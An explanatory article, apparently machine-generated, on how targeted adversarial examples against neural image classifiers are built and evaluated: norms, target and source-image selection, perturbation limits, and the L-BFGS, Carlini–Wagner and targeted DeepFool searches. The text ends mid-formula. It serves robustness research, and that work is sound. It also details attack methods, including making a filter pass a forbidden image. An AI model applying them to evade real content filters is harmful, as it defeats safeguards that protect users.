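# Targeted adversarial examples for neural image classifiers: how they are made and how they behave

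## What a targeted adversarial example is

A targeted adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a neural network assigns it one particular wrong class, chosen in advance. For example, a person looking at an altered picture of a bus still sees a bus, but the network classifies it as an ostrich. The unaltered picture is the source image, the chosen wrong class is the target class, and the difference between the altered picture and the source image is the perturbation. Researchers make most of these images and use them to find out how small a change can make a classifier fail.

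### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list. The image is a list of numbers, with one per pixel for brightness if it is greyscale, or three per pixel for red, green and blue if it is colour. Researchers usually scale these values to run from 0 (fully off) to 1 (fully on). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 values.

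The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a table of weights, adds a set of constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants step by step to reduce the network's errors on labelled images. After training they stay fixed, so the same image always produces the same result.

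The last layer produces one raw score for each class, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the class with the highest logit is the classifier's answer. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁ to zₖ into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Suppose we give a three-class classifier a photograph of a cat, then a slightly altered copy meant to be classified as "ostrich", the target class.

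| Class | Logit, source image | Probability | Logit, altered image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.0 | 84.4% | 2.5 | 33.1% |
| Dog | 2.0 | 11.4% | 1.5 | 12.2% |
| Ostrich | 1.0 | 4.2% | 3.0 | 54.7% |

The altered image succeeds because ostrich now has the highest logit. The attack's confidence, meaning the softmax probability of the target class, is only 54.7%. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change any probability, and a class whose logit is 2 higher than another's is always about 7.4 times as probable. Softmax also has no "none of these" option, so any probability the cat loses must go to the dog or the ostrich.

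### How to measure the change

Researchers usually make "slightly" precise with a norm, which measures the size of the whole perturbation as a single number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses the three common norms. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. If a perturbation raises one greyscale pixel by 0.03, lowers another by 0.04 and leaves the rest alone, its L0 size is 2, its L2 size is 0.05 and its L-infinity size is 0.04.

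A perturbation can be small under one of the three norms and large under another. Image files commonly store each value in 255 steps, and a perturbation that moves every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8 of those steps has an L-infinity size of only 0.031 but an L2 size of about 12. Switching one greyscale pixel from black to white has an L2 size of 1, yet a viewer would be more likely to notice it. Perturbations with a small L0 size can also produce the chosen class. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reached that class in 97.1% of attempts on images of handwritten digits while changing about 4% of the pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the norms matches human perception well. Researchers keep using them largely because they are exact and make results comparable.

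The altered image must also be a valid image, so every pixel value has to stay between 0 and 1. A pixel at 0.99 can rise by only 0.01, even if the norm would permit a larger change.

### One class or any class

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the targeted problem down in the form that most later work follows. For a source image x, a classifier C and a target class t, find the perturbation δ that solves:

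minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The untargeted problem replaces the condition C(x + δ) = t with the weaker condition that C(x + δ) differs from the correct class. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) treats both as the same problem with different sets of acceptable answers: one label in the targeted case and every incorrect label in the untargeted case. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the untargeted case has 999 acceptable answers.

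Requiring a specific class makes the search harder. In the example above, the cat's logit starts 2 above the dog's and 3 above the ostrich's. An untargeted search succeeds as soon as either one overtakes the cat's, and the dog's is closer. A search for "ostrich" has to close the larger gap and also keep the dog's logit below the ostrich's. This may be difficult, since a change that makes the picture less like a cat can easily make it more like a dog. With 1,000 classes, the target logit has to exceed 999 others at once.

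A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class. An untargeted search can cross from the source image's region into whichever other region is nearest. A targeted search must reach one specific region, which may be far away or behind others. Carlini and Wagner point out that one could solve the untargeted problem by running a targeted search for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the source image. The smallest targeted perturbation is therefore at least as large as the smallest untargeted one, and the two are equal only when the target is the nearest wrong class.

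Some target classes are also much harder to reach than others. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed random noise to a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Of the noise images that the network classified as objects, it labelled about half as frogs and none as airplanes or trucks. When the researchers altered the noise by one step towards a chosen class, they got a truck every time, but an airplane in only 24.7% of attempts. These percentages are weak evidence about normal source images, because the experiment started from noise. They do show that producing a specific wrong label is a different task from producing any wrong label, and that how rarely a class turns up by accident is a poor guide to how hard it is to produce on purpose.

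Authors use slightly different terms. Papernot and colleagues use "source/target misclassification" for altering an existing image so that the classifier assigns it a chosen class, and "targeted misclassification" for producing any input that is assigned that class, including meaningless speckle. Most later authors call the first of these "targeted".

### The 2013 discovery and its explanations

By 2013, spammers had been evading learned filters for a decade by adding innocent words to their emails. Szegedy and colleagues found that networks which recognised photographs very well would give a different answer after changes that people could hardly see. They used a standard optimisation routine to alter photographs for AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, and the network labelled all the altered images in their published figure as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen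 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps.

Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another, and any explanation has to account for this as well as for the fragility of a single network. The researchers split a set of 60,000 handwritten digits in half and trained separate networks on each half. When the changes made to fool one network were enlarged somewhat, they caused errors on 43% of digits in a network of the same design trained on the other half. Random noise of the same size caused errors on 2.7%.

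Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" scattered densely among normal images but too improbable to turn up in a test set. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this a year later for two reasons. When they moved an image steadily in one adversarial direction, the network misclassified it over long, continuous ranges. Scattered pockets also would not explain why separately trained networks make the same mistakes.

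Their explanation was that networks behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, with weights of average size 0.01. Shifting every value by a single step of 1/255, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the logit by about 5.9, which is more than enough to overcome the cat's lead. With random noise of the same size, the effects on the logit mostly cancel out.

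Later tests only partly support the linear account. A network built from simple nonlinear units is exactly linear only within small patches of image space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different patches, and that the adversarial direction crosses more patch boundaries than a random one. This rules out the strict form of the linear account, but the network could still respond almost linearly if its slopes are similar across those patches. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), Li, Fan and colleagues weakened the linear response of small digit classifiers by penalising large weights. The penalty clearly affected the classifiers' confidence on perturbed digits but had no consistent effect on their error rate. Confidence also fell when the researchers removed the requirement that probabilities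 add up to one.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed adversarial examples to faint patterns in photographs that predict the class well but mean nothing to people. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, and a perturbation works by adding the target class's patterns to the source image. To test this, they gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random target class, perturbed it until a standard network assigned that class, and relabelled it as that class. Nearly all the labels now looked wrong to people. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. It could only have learned this from the patterns in the perturbations. Two networks trained on similar data would pick up similar patterns, which explains why the same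 adversarial example can fool both.

This is the best supported explanation, but it does not cover every case. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting points and tested whether targeted examples made for the original also changed the copies' outputs. With an L-infinity limit of 3/255, about 40% of the successful examples shifted the copies' averaged output by less than a tenth of the usual distance between real images of the two classes. Those examples seem to exploit quirks of a single network. At 8/255 the share was 0.2%, so the features account appears to fit larger perturbations better than very small ones.

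A newer proposal, from Gorton and Lewis (2025) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so that features overlap and many small changes to overlapping features can add up to a false signal. In toy models, more overlap brought more vulnerability. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, likewise found in synthetic settings that overlap alone is enough to cause vulnerability. Nobody has yet managed to vary the overlap directly in a real image classifier. Crawford and colleagues describe the features theory as widely accepted, while Gorton and Lewis see no consensus.

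### Testing on the same model or on another

A white-box test uses full access to the model, including its weights and its gradients, which measure how each logit changes with each pixel value. The tester makes the example on that model and checks it there. In a transfer test, the tester makes the example on one model, the surrogate, and then tests it on another, the victim, without having used the victim at all to make it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts transfer as one of three kinds of black-box attack; the other two query the victim and use the scores or labels it returns. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also has a separate heading for transferability.

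The two tests can give very different results for the same images. Wang and colleagues used a basic iterative method to make untargeted examples on ResNet-50. The examples fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, an older and broadly similar network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, which has a quite different architecture, 7.5% of the time. These figures count any wrong answer as a success. Targeted examples make another model output the chosen class even less often. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was used to make the images and which was tested on them.

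### Who makes them, and why

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give three common reasons for this kind of testing. The first is security. Someone may want a filter to pass a forbidden image as harmless, and only that particular wrong answer is useful to them. They are cautious about more dramatic scenarios, noting that real attackers may have little financial motive to confuse a self-driving car about road signs. The second reason is to find worst cases that random testing would miss. A system that fails on one input in a billion will pass a million random trials more than 99.9% of the time. The third is scientific, since a network that performs as well as people on ordinary photographs but fails under changes they cannot see must be doing the task differently.

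Much of the work on targeted examples tests other researchers' defences. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner built stronger searches and found targeted examples for every image they tried on the defended networks. Finding an example proves that the model fails at that distance from the source image, but a failed search proves much less, because a stronger search may still find one.

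## Choosing the images, the target class and the allowed change

Before starting the search, the tester chooses a target class, a set of source images and the largest perturbation to allow. Each choice can change the measured success rate by 30 percentage points or more, even with the same models and search method. The target class and perturbation limit can also reverse the ranking of competing methods.

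### Which wrong class to aim for

A classifier's logits rank all the classes for a given image. Testers usually target the runner-up (the highest-ranked wrong class), the least likely class (the lowest-ranked), or a class drawn at random.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the least likely class as a target in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, many of them closely related. Untargeted searches often produced mistakes they considered uninteresting, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. The least likely class is usually very unlike the true one, so a successful attack is more like making the classifier mistake a dog for an airplane.

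Carlini and Wagner measured how much more change a distant target needs. They searched for the smallest perturbation on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with full access to Inception v3, a widely used classifier. They estimated the easiest and hardest cases from 100 randomly drawn classes. Their searches always reached the target, at these average sizes:

| Target class | L0 (pixels changed) | L2 | L-infinity |
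|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest wrong class | 48 | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| Random class | 410 | 0.96 | 0.006 |
| Least likely class | 5,200 | 2.22 | 0.010 |

The hardest targets need about 2.5 times as much change as the easiest when change is measured in L-infinity, 7 times as much in L2 and more than 100 times as much in L0. Testing only easy targets can also make a weak method look strong. A search that takes a single step along the gradient's signs succeeded on every image when any wrong class would do, and needed no more change than the best search. It succeeded 2% of the time with random targets and never with the least likely class.

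The same thing happens when the tester checks the examples on another model. A search works by reducing a number called the loss. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) compared three losses using target classes progressively lower in the source image's ranking. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the target class's softmax probability, the logit loss is minus the target logit, and Po+Trip is a more elaborate loss from earlier work. The figures are the percentage of examples that the victim model assigned to the target class.

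| Target's place in the ranking | Logit loss | Cross-entropy loss | Po+Trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd (runner-up) | 83.8% | 89.9% | 82.6% |
| 10th | 81.3% | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| 200th | 75.0% | 49.7% | 58.4% |
| 500th | 71.0% | 43.1% | 53.6% |
| 800th | 65.1% | 37.0% | 49.1% |
| 1000th (least likely) | 52.8% | 25.1% | 38.2% |

Testing only the runner-up class as the target would suggest that cross-entropy is the best of the three losses. By tenth place it is already the worst, and for the least likely class it succeeds less than half as often as the logit loss, probably because its gradient shrinks as the target's probability rises. Its success rate falls by 40 points between 2nd and 200th place and by another 25 over the remaining 800 places. A random target will usually fall below 200th place, so random targets would have put the losses in the right order here, but they would still have overstated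 how well each one does in the worst case.

A second weakness of runner-up targets is that altered images often end up in a high-ranked class even when the attack aimed for another. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined 289,244 adversarial examples that had fooled a second model. The attacks had targeted randomly chosen classes, yet about 71% of the examples were classified as one of the top five classes for the unaltered image. Of the examples made from pictures of dogs and their relatives, 84.6% were classified as another class in the same group. If the target is the runner-up, some of these accidental misclassifications will count as successes.

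Rank does not fully determine difficulty, because some classes are hard to reach from almost any starting image. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports success rates on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. On one victim model, the rate was 95.3% for "bicycle" and 14.6% for "road". "Road" was also the hardest of the five listed classes on two other victims, at 15.5% and 26.5%. The paper attributes this to models recognising such classes by colour or other broad features, which a small perturbation cannot easily imitate. A test with only a few target classes could therefore make an attack look much stronger or weaker than it is, depending on the classes chosen.

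Similarity between the source and target images may also affect whether an attack succeeds, though the evidence is weak. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) covers twelve models that take both images and text. On all twelve, the source and target images were slightly more similar in successful attempts than in failed ones. The comparison was made after the fact, so it cannot establish that similarity caused the success.

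### Which images to start from

Most ImageNet studies use a sample of source images, often 1,000, because running the search on every image takes a lot of computation. Testers normally keep only images that the model classifies correctly. Otherwise, some images would count as successes before anyone changed them.

Some correctly classified images are much easier than others to turn into adversarial examples. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) took all 19,025 images in ImageNet's validation set that seven models classified correctly. They first altered these images without any adversarial search, by adding random noise or shifting every pixel value by the same amount. The changes could be fairly strong, up to 38/255 per value. They called the 9,615 images (about half) for which this changed at least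 one model's answer fragile, and treated the other 9,410 as hard.

They then made adversarial examples from every image on each model and tested them on the other six. To see how much the choice of images matters, they drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each. The success rate for a given pair of models differed by up to 12.5 points between the lowest and highest samples.

That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it compares the extremes of 10,000 draws, and ordinary sampling error would produce a range almost as wide. About 95% of random samples of 1,000 should fall within 3 points of the average. A 2-point difference between two papers that used different samples therefore means very little, but a 10-point difference is unlikely to come from sampling alone.

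Selection that is not random can do far more. Ozbulak and colleagues found a cheap way to predict which images are easy: divide the second-highest softmax probability by the highest. For a photograph that a model gives 84.4% for cat and 11.4% for dog, the ratio is 0.14. A ratio near one means that the model was almost undecided. They made examples on DenseNet-121 and tested them on VGG-16, with these average success rates:

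| Search method | Lowest tenth by ratio | All images | Highest tenth by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 search | 0.8% | 16.7% | 55.8% |
| Projected gradient descent (repeated small steps within a limit) | 5.4% | 33.6% | 75.4% |
| Momentum method (steps that also follow earlier gradients) | 80.0% | 90.5% | 95.6% |

A tester who chose clear, typical photographs would get a much lower success rate than one who chose cluttered ones. The effect is smaller for the momentum method, partly because it succeeds on most images anyway. Leaving out the images with the highest and lowest ratios narrowed the 12.5-point range to 7.6 points.

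These rates count any wrong answer on the victim model as a success, so they cannot be applied directly to targeted transfer. An image close to the boundary with its second-ranked class may be no closer than other images to the boundary with a class ranked 800th. For targeted examples, *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021) reports that success depends on the source image's class, but that the best source class changes with the target and no source class was easy to turn into every other class.

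Much of the work on transfer now uses the same set of images, called the ImageNet-compatible dataset. It comes from a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes how the organisers built it. They collected images that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave competitors 1,000 images for development, which became the usual benchmark, and kept another 5,000 secret for the final scoring.

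Each image in the set comes with its true class and an assigned target class, so two papers can run the same 1,000 attempts. Zhao and colleagues used the assigned targets in their main experiments, and Wang and colleagues used the same set for their 2026 benchmark. Sharing a set removes sampling differences between papers, but it is still a single sample, and a method tuned on it for years may do slightly worse on other photographs. Papers can also prepare the images differently. Zhao and colleagues used them at 299 by 299 pixels, while Wang and colleagues shrank them to 224 by 224.

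### Smallest change or fixed limit

A tester can look for the smallest perturbation that reaches the target class, or fix a limit, written ε, and check whether any perturbation within it reaches that class. Suppose the smallest L-infinity perturbations that work for five source images are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 steps of 1/255. Their average is 4.8 steps, and the success rate is 60% with a limit of 4/255, 80% with 8/255 and 100% with 16/255. The five smallest perturbations give more information than the success rate at one limit, because a reader can use them to calculate the success rate at every limit.

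Finding the distances takes longer. Carlini and Wagner's L2 and L-infinity searches were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier methods. An average distance can also be misleading if some searches fail, because it excludes them. For the hardest targets on handwritten digits, one loss that Carlini and Wagner tried gave an average L2 distance of 2.93 but reached the target in only 18% of attempts. Their preferred loss averaged 6.03 and succeeded every time. The first average is smaller because it leaves out most of the difficult cases.

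A fixed limit is more practical for transfer tests. An example that only just reaches the target class on the surrogate often fails on another model, so the search should use the full allowed change. The two most common limits are 8/255 and 16/255 in L-infinity, or 0.031 and 0.063 on the scale from 0 to 1. Both are large for a white-box test of an undefended model. Carlini and Wagner needed only 0.010 on average even for the least likely class, so nearly every competent search will succeed at either limit, and the success rate will hardly distinguish one search from another.

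In transfer tests, the limit on the allowed change can determine which method does better. Zhao and colleagues compared the logit loss with TTP, a method that trains a separate image generator for each target class, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim. TTP led by 79.6% to 75.9% at a limit of 16/255, but the logit loss led by 44.5% to 37.5% at 8/255. They suggest that TTP depends on drawing recognisable patterns of the target class, which require a larger change to the image.

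### What people can see at the common limits

The 16/255 limit dates from the early work on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues kept their later experiments at or below it because they thought people would see such perturbations only as slight noise, if at all. The 2017 competition used limits from 4/255 to 16/255, according to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which describes the winning entries. Transfer studies have mostly kept to 16/255. Wang and colleagues used it in 2026, and *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) calls it the standard protocol. Tests of models trained to resist perturbations more often use 8/255.

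People can often see changes of this size. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been altered. The participants did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, spotted most of the altered images at 4/255, and spotted over 80% at 8/255. For *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared originals and altered copies side by side and rated the difference as 1 (not visible), 2 (visible) or 3 (annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for limits up to 8/255 and rose above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255.

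*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower detection. Participants looking for altered images identified 42% of them at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The method that made the images probably accounts for part of the difference. In the paper's second test, ten people saw 40 images, each altered at 16/255 by one of four methods, and were asked to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method and about 30% of those from two others. The studies also used different photographs and instructions, so there is no single limit below which a perturbation is invisible.

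Some researchers also measure the change with LPIPS, which compares two images by the activity they produce inside a neural network and follows human judgement more closely than a norm does. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between one version of LPIPS and how easily people noticed adversarial changes, and found it a better guide than L2. In *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, the average LPIPS distance was 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. *RAID* avoids calling any of these perturbations imperceptible, because a low distance does not prove that a viewer would miss the change.

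An L-infinity limit also restricts the total amount of change only loosely. At 16/255, the L2 size of a perturbation to a 224 by 224 colour image can be anything up to about 24. In the DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 test above, the successful examples from projected gradient descent and from the momentum method had similar average L-infinity sizes (0.06 and 0.07), but their average L2 sizes were 6.9 and 20.4. Some of the momentum method's large lead in that test may therefore come from changing more of the image.

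*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) describes perturbations made without using any model's gradients and as large as possible in L2 within an L-infinity limit of 0.1. They caused errors on 39.1% of images sent to Google's image recognition service and 16.5% of those sent to Amazon's, more than many purpose-built methods did within the same limit. *Measuring the Transferability of $\ell_\infty$ Attacks by the $\ell_2$ Norm* (2021) warns that a method can seem to transfer better simply because its changes are more visible, and recommends controlling the L2 size too.

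### What to state with a success rate

For another tester to compare a targeted success rate with their own, the report needs to give:

- how the tester chose the target classes, and on which model if the choice depended on a ranking;
- which source images the tester used, how many there were, and which models had to classify them correctly first;
- the image size, and the norm and limit with their scale, since "ε = 16" and "ε = 0.063" can mean the same thing;
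- the average L2 size of the perturbations as well as the L-infinity limit;
- whether the search looked for the smallest perturbation or used a fixed limit, and how any average treats failed searches;
- the surrogate and victim models, and whether success means the target class or any wrong class.

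## Finding the smallest change that reaches the target class

For most networks, the smallest perturbation that reaches the target class is very hard to compute exactly, so testers approximate it by searching. If a search finds a perturbation that works, the true minimum is that size or smaller.

### A classifier with two pixels

A classifier small enough to solve by hand illustrates the goal of these searches. Its images have two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and its three logits are 10x₁, 10x₂ and a constant 4. The source image is (0.8, 0.2), which gives logits of 8, 2 and 4, so the classifier assigns a probability of 98% to class 1 and 0.2% to class 2, the target.

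For class 2 to come first, 10x₂ must be at least as large as both 10x₁ and 4, so pixel 2 must be at least as bright as pixel 1 and at least 0.4. The boundary between classes 1 and 2 is the line x₁ = x₂, and the shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle. Following that path lowers pixel 1 by 0.3 and raises pixel 2 by 0.3, which gives (0.5, 0.5). Pixel 2 is then above 0.4, so the second condition also holds. The L2 size of the perturbation is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42.

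At (0.5, 0.5) the logits are 5, 5 and 4. The target ties for the highest logit, with a confidence of 0.42, and any tiny step further makes it the predicted class. The smallest change always ends at the edge of the target's region, because an image deeper inside could be moved closer to the source image and still keep the target class.

A tester who wants a clearer result can require the target's logit to exceed both rivals by a margin, for example 4. Then 10x₂ must be at least 10x₁ + 4 and at least 8. The nearest point that meets the first condition is (0.3, 0.7), but the target's logit there is 7, only 3 above the constant. The nearest point that meets both conditions is (0.4, 0.8).

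| Image | Pixels | Logits | Margin | L2 size of change | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | (0.8, 0.2) | 8, 2, 4 | −6 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Smallest change | (0.5, 0.5) | 5, 5, 4 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Smallest change with a margin of 4 | (0.4, 0.8) | 4, 8, 4 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

The smallest change also depends on the norm. In L-infinity, (0.5, 0.5) is again the nearest point, at a distance of 0.3. In L0, changing one pixel is enough, since raising pixel 2 to 0.8 makes the first two logits equal. Lowering pixel 1 instead would not work, because the target's logit would stay at 2, below the constant.

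### Box-constrained L-BFGS

A real network has no simple line to aim for, and the condition "the classifier returns the target class" is either true or false, which gives a search no direction to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with cross-entropy loss, which falls smoothly as the target's probability rises. Their 2013 method minimises:

c · ‖δ‖₂ + loss(x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

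L-BFGS is a standard optimisation routine that uses its last few gradients to estimate how a function curves, which lets it choose better steps than it could from the latest gradient alone. The box-constrained version keeps the image inside the box formed by the lower and upper bounds on its pixels.

The weight c sets how heavily distance from the original image is penalised. On the two-pixel classifier, any c above about 14 leaves the image unchanged. Between 14 and 7.1, the image moves towards class 2 but does not reach it. Just below 7.1 it crosses the boundary, and at lower weights it goes well past, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the target's probability rises. The method therefore repeats the minimisation with different values of c and keeps the closest image that reaches the target. The paper describes looking for the smallest c that works, but c multiplies the distance here,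 so the closest image comes from the largest c that works.

Szegedy and colleagues state that this would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no false low points), but is only an approximation for neural networks. With three or more classes, even the convex case is not quite exact. The two-pixel classifier has a convex loss, yet the method crosses the boundary at (0.535, 0.535), an L2 distance of 0.427 instead of 0.424, which is an error of under 1%. This happens because cross-entropy also falls when class 3 loses probability, so the method raises pixel 2 slightly more than the smallest change would.

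In practice, the method found a close adversarial example for every image the researchers tried. On handwritten digits, two small networks misclassified every training image after an average change of about 0.06 per pixel, or an L2 norm of about 1.6. Random noise more than ten times as strong made the digits barely readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

The main drawback is that every value of c needs a full optimisation. Goodfellow and colleagues described the method as reliable but needing too much computation to run repeatedly while training a network. It can also fail completely, as Carlini and Wagner found on defensively distilled networks. Distillation had increased the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482, which made the gradients after softmax so small that the computer rounded them to zero. L-BFGS worked again when they gave it a loss computed from the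 logits, so the original loss had caused the failure rather than the optimisation routine.

### The Carlini and Wagner method

Carlini and Wagner kept the idea of adding a distance to a weighted loss, but changed the loss, the handling of the pixel bounds and the way of choosing the weight. Their L2 search minimises:

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(highest other logit − target logit, −κ)

Here c multiplies the loss, whereas in the 2013 formula it multiplies the distance. While the target's logit is below the highest other logit, f is positive, and reducing it means raising the target's logit or lowering the highest other one. Once the margin reaches κ, f stays at −κ, so only the distance is left to reduce. On the two-pixel classifier, κ = 0 gives (0.5, 0.5) and κ = 4 gives (0.4, 0.8). The same κ can correspond to different confidences, because softmax also depends on the logits of the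 remaining classes.

The researchers chose this form after comparing seven losses. For the hardest target classes on handwritten digits, the average L2 change was 6.03 with this loss and 7.76 with cross-entropy.

#### Removing the pixel bounds

A search can keep pixels in range by clipping them after every step, but this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. It can instead clip them inside the function it minimises. A pixel may then drift far out of range, where its gradient is zero and nothing brings it back. Carlini and Wagner avoided both problems by searching over a new variable w:

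x′ᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1 and w needs no bounds. The two-pixel source image becomes w = (0.69, −0.69), and the smallest-change solution is w = (0, 0). As a side effect, nearly black or white pixels respond slowly to changes in w. A small change in w moves a mid-grey pixel by half that amount, but moves a pixel at 0.99 by only 2% of it.

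The tanh substitution is convenient, but it did not give the smallest changes. With the chosen loss and the hardest digit targets, the average change was 5.89 with clipping after every step, 6.03 with tanh, and 7.50 with clipping inside the objective function.

#### Searching for the weight

On the two-pixel classifier with κ = 0, the search reaches the target once c is 0.06. At 0.03 it stops halfway, at (0.65, 0.35). Any c above 0.06 gives the same answer, because the boundaries are straight and the loss is flat beyond them. With κ = 4, values of c between 0.06 and 0.12 reach the target class but not the full margin, so the tester has to check the margin as well as the class.

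On a real network, the weight c can also be too large. The first steps then mostly reduce the loss and give little weight to distance, so the search may end further from the original image than necessary. On handwritten digits, searches with c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while those with c above 1 always succeeded but made larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore used binary search to find the smallest weight that worked, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best they found at any weight, and in 98% it was within 30%.

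When comparing losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 steps for each value, or 200,000 steps per image. They used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for every variable. Most of these steps were unnecessary, since Adam usually came close to its final result within 1,000 steps for each value. The full L2 method also starts from several random points near the source image, because a single descent can get stuck in a local minimum.

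The search treats pixel values as continuous, and some of its perturbations were so small that rounding to multiples of 1/255 could undo them. When rounding did so, the researchers changed one pixel value at a time until the classifier assigned the rounded image to the target class, which never failed.

#### L0 and L-infinity

The L0 norm counts changed pixels and has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner use the L2 search. They run it, estimate how much each pixel's change contributed to the result, and fix the least useful pixel at its original value. They repeat this with the remaining pixels until the L2 search fails. Every pixel in the final set is necessary for the search to succeed, but a different set may be smaller. On the two-pixel classifier, both pixels contribute equally at (0.5, 0.5). If the method fixes pixel 2 first, changing pixel 1 alone cannot reach the target, so the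 method returns a two-pixel change even though changing pixel 2 alone would be enough.

L-infinity distance counts only the largest change, so each step reduces that change but lets another grow just past it, and the search swings back and forth. To prevent this, the attack penalises every change above a threshold τ, which starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time the search gets all changes below it. Both methods begin with a very small c and double it until the search succeeds.

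#### The original results

The table gives the average change needed for a randomly chosen target class. All the searches in it succeeded every time.

| Norm | Search | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | Carlini and Wagner | 16 | 13 |
| L0 (pixels) | Papernot and colleagues, better of two versions | 45 | 58 |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 |
| L-infinity | Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 |
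| L-infinity | Repeated gradient-sign steps | 0.19 | 0.014 |

The improvement was large in L0 and small in L-infinity. The paper reports that its searches found closer examples than earlier methods did for every norm and dataset, but its own figures show that for the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, repeated gradient-sign steps needed an L-infinity change of 0.0078, against 0.0092 for the new method. The new method had a clearer advantage on ImageNet, where repeated gradient-sign steps needed a change about three times as large to reach the least likely class.

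No search took longer than a few minutes per image. The older L0 search could not run on ImageNet because comparing every pair of pixel values takes about 69 billion operations per step.

### Targeted forms of DeepFool

DeepFool, an untargeted method from 2015, does not use the weight c. It treats the network as if it were linear, calculates where the nearest class boundary would then be, and moves the image there. Real boundaries curve, so it repeats both steps until the class changes. The estimates are rough, and on ImageNet its average L2 change was 0.91, nearly three times what Carlini and Wagner's search needed for the easiest wrong class.

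Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation*, adapted it to a chosen class. If z_t is the target logit and z_s the logit of the source image's class, each step is:

r = |z_t − z_s| / ‖w‖₂² · w, where w = ∇z_t − ∇z_s

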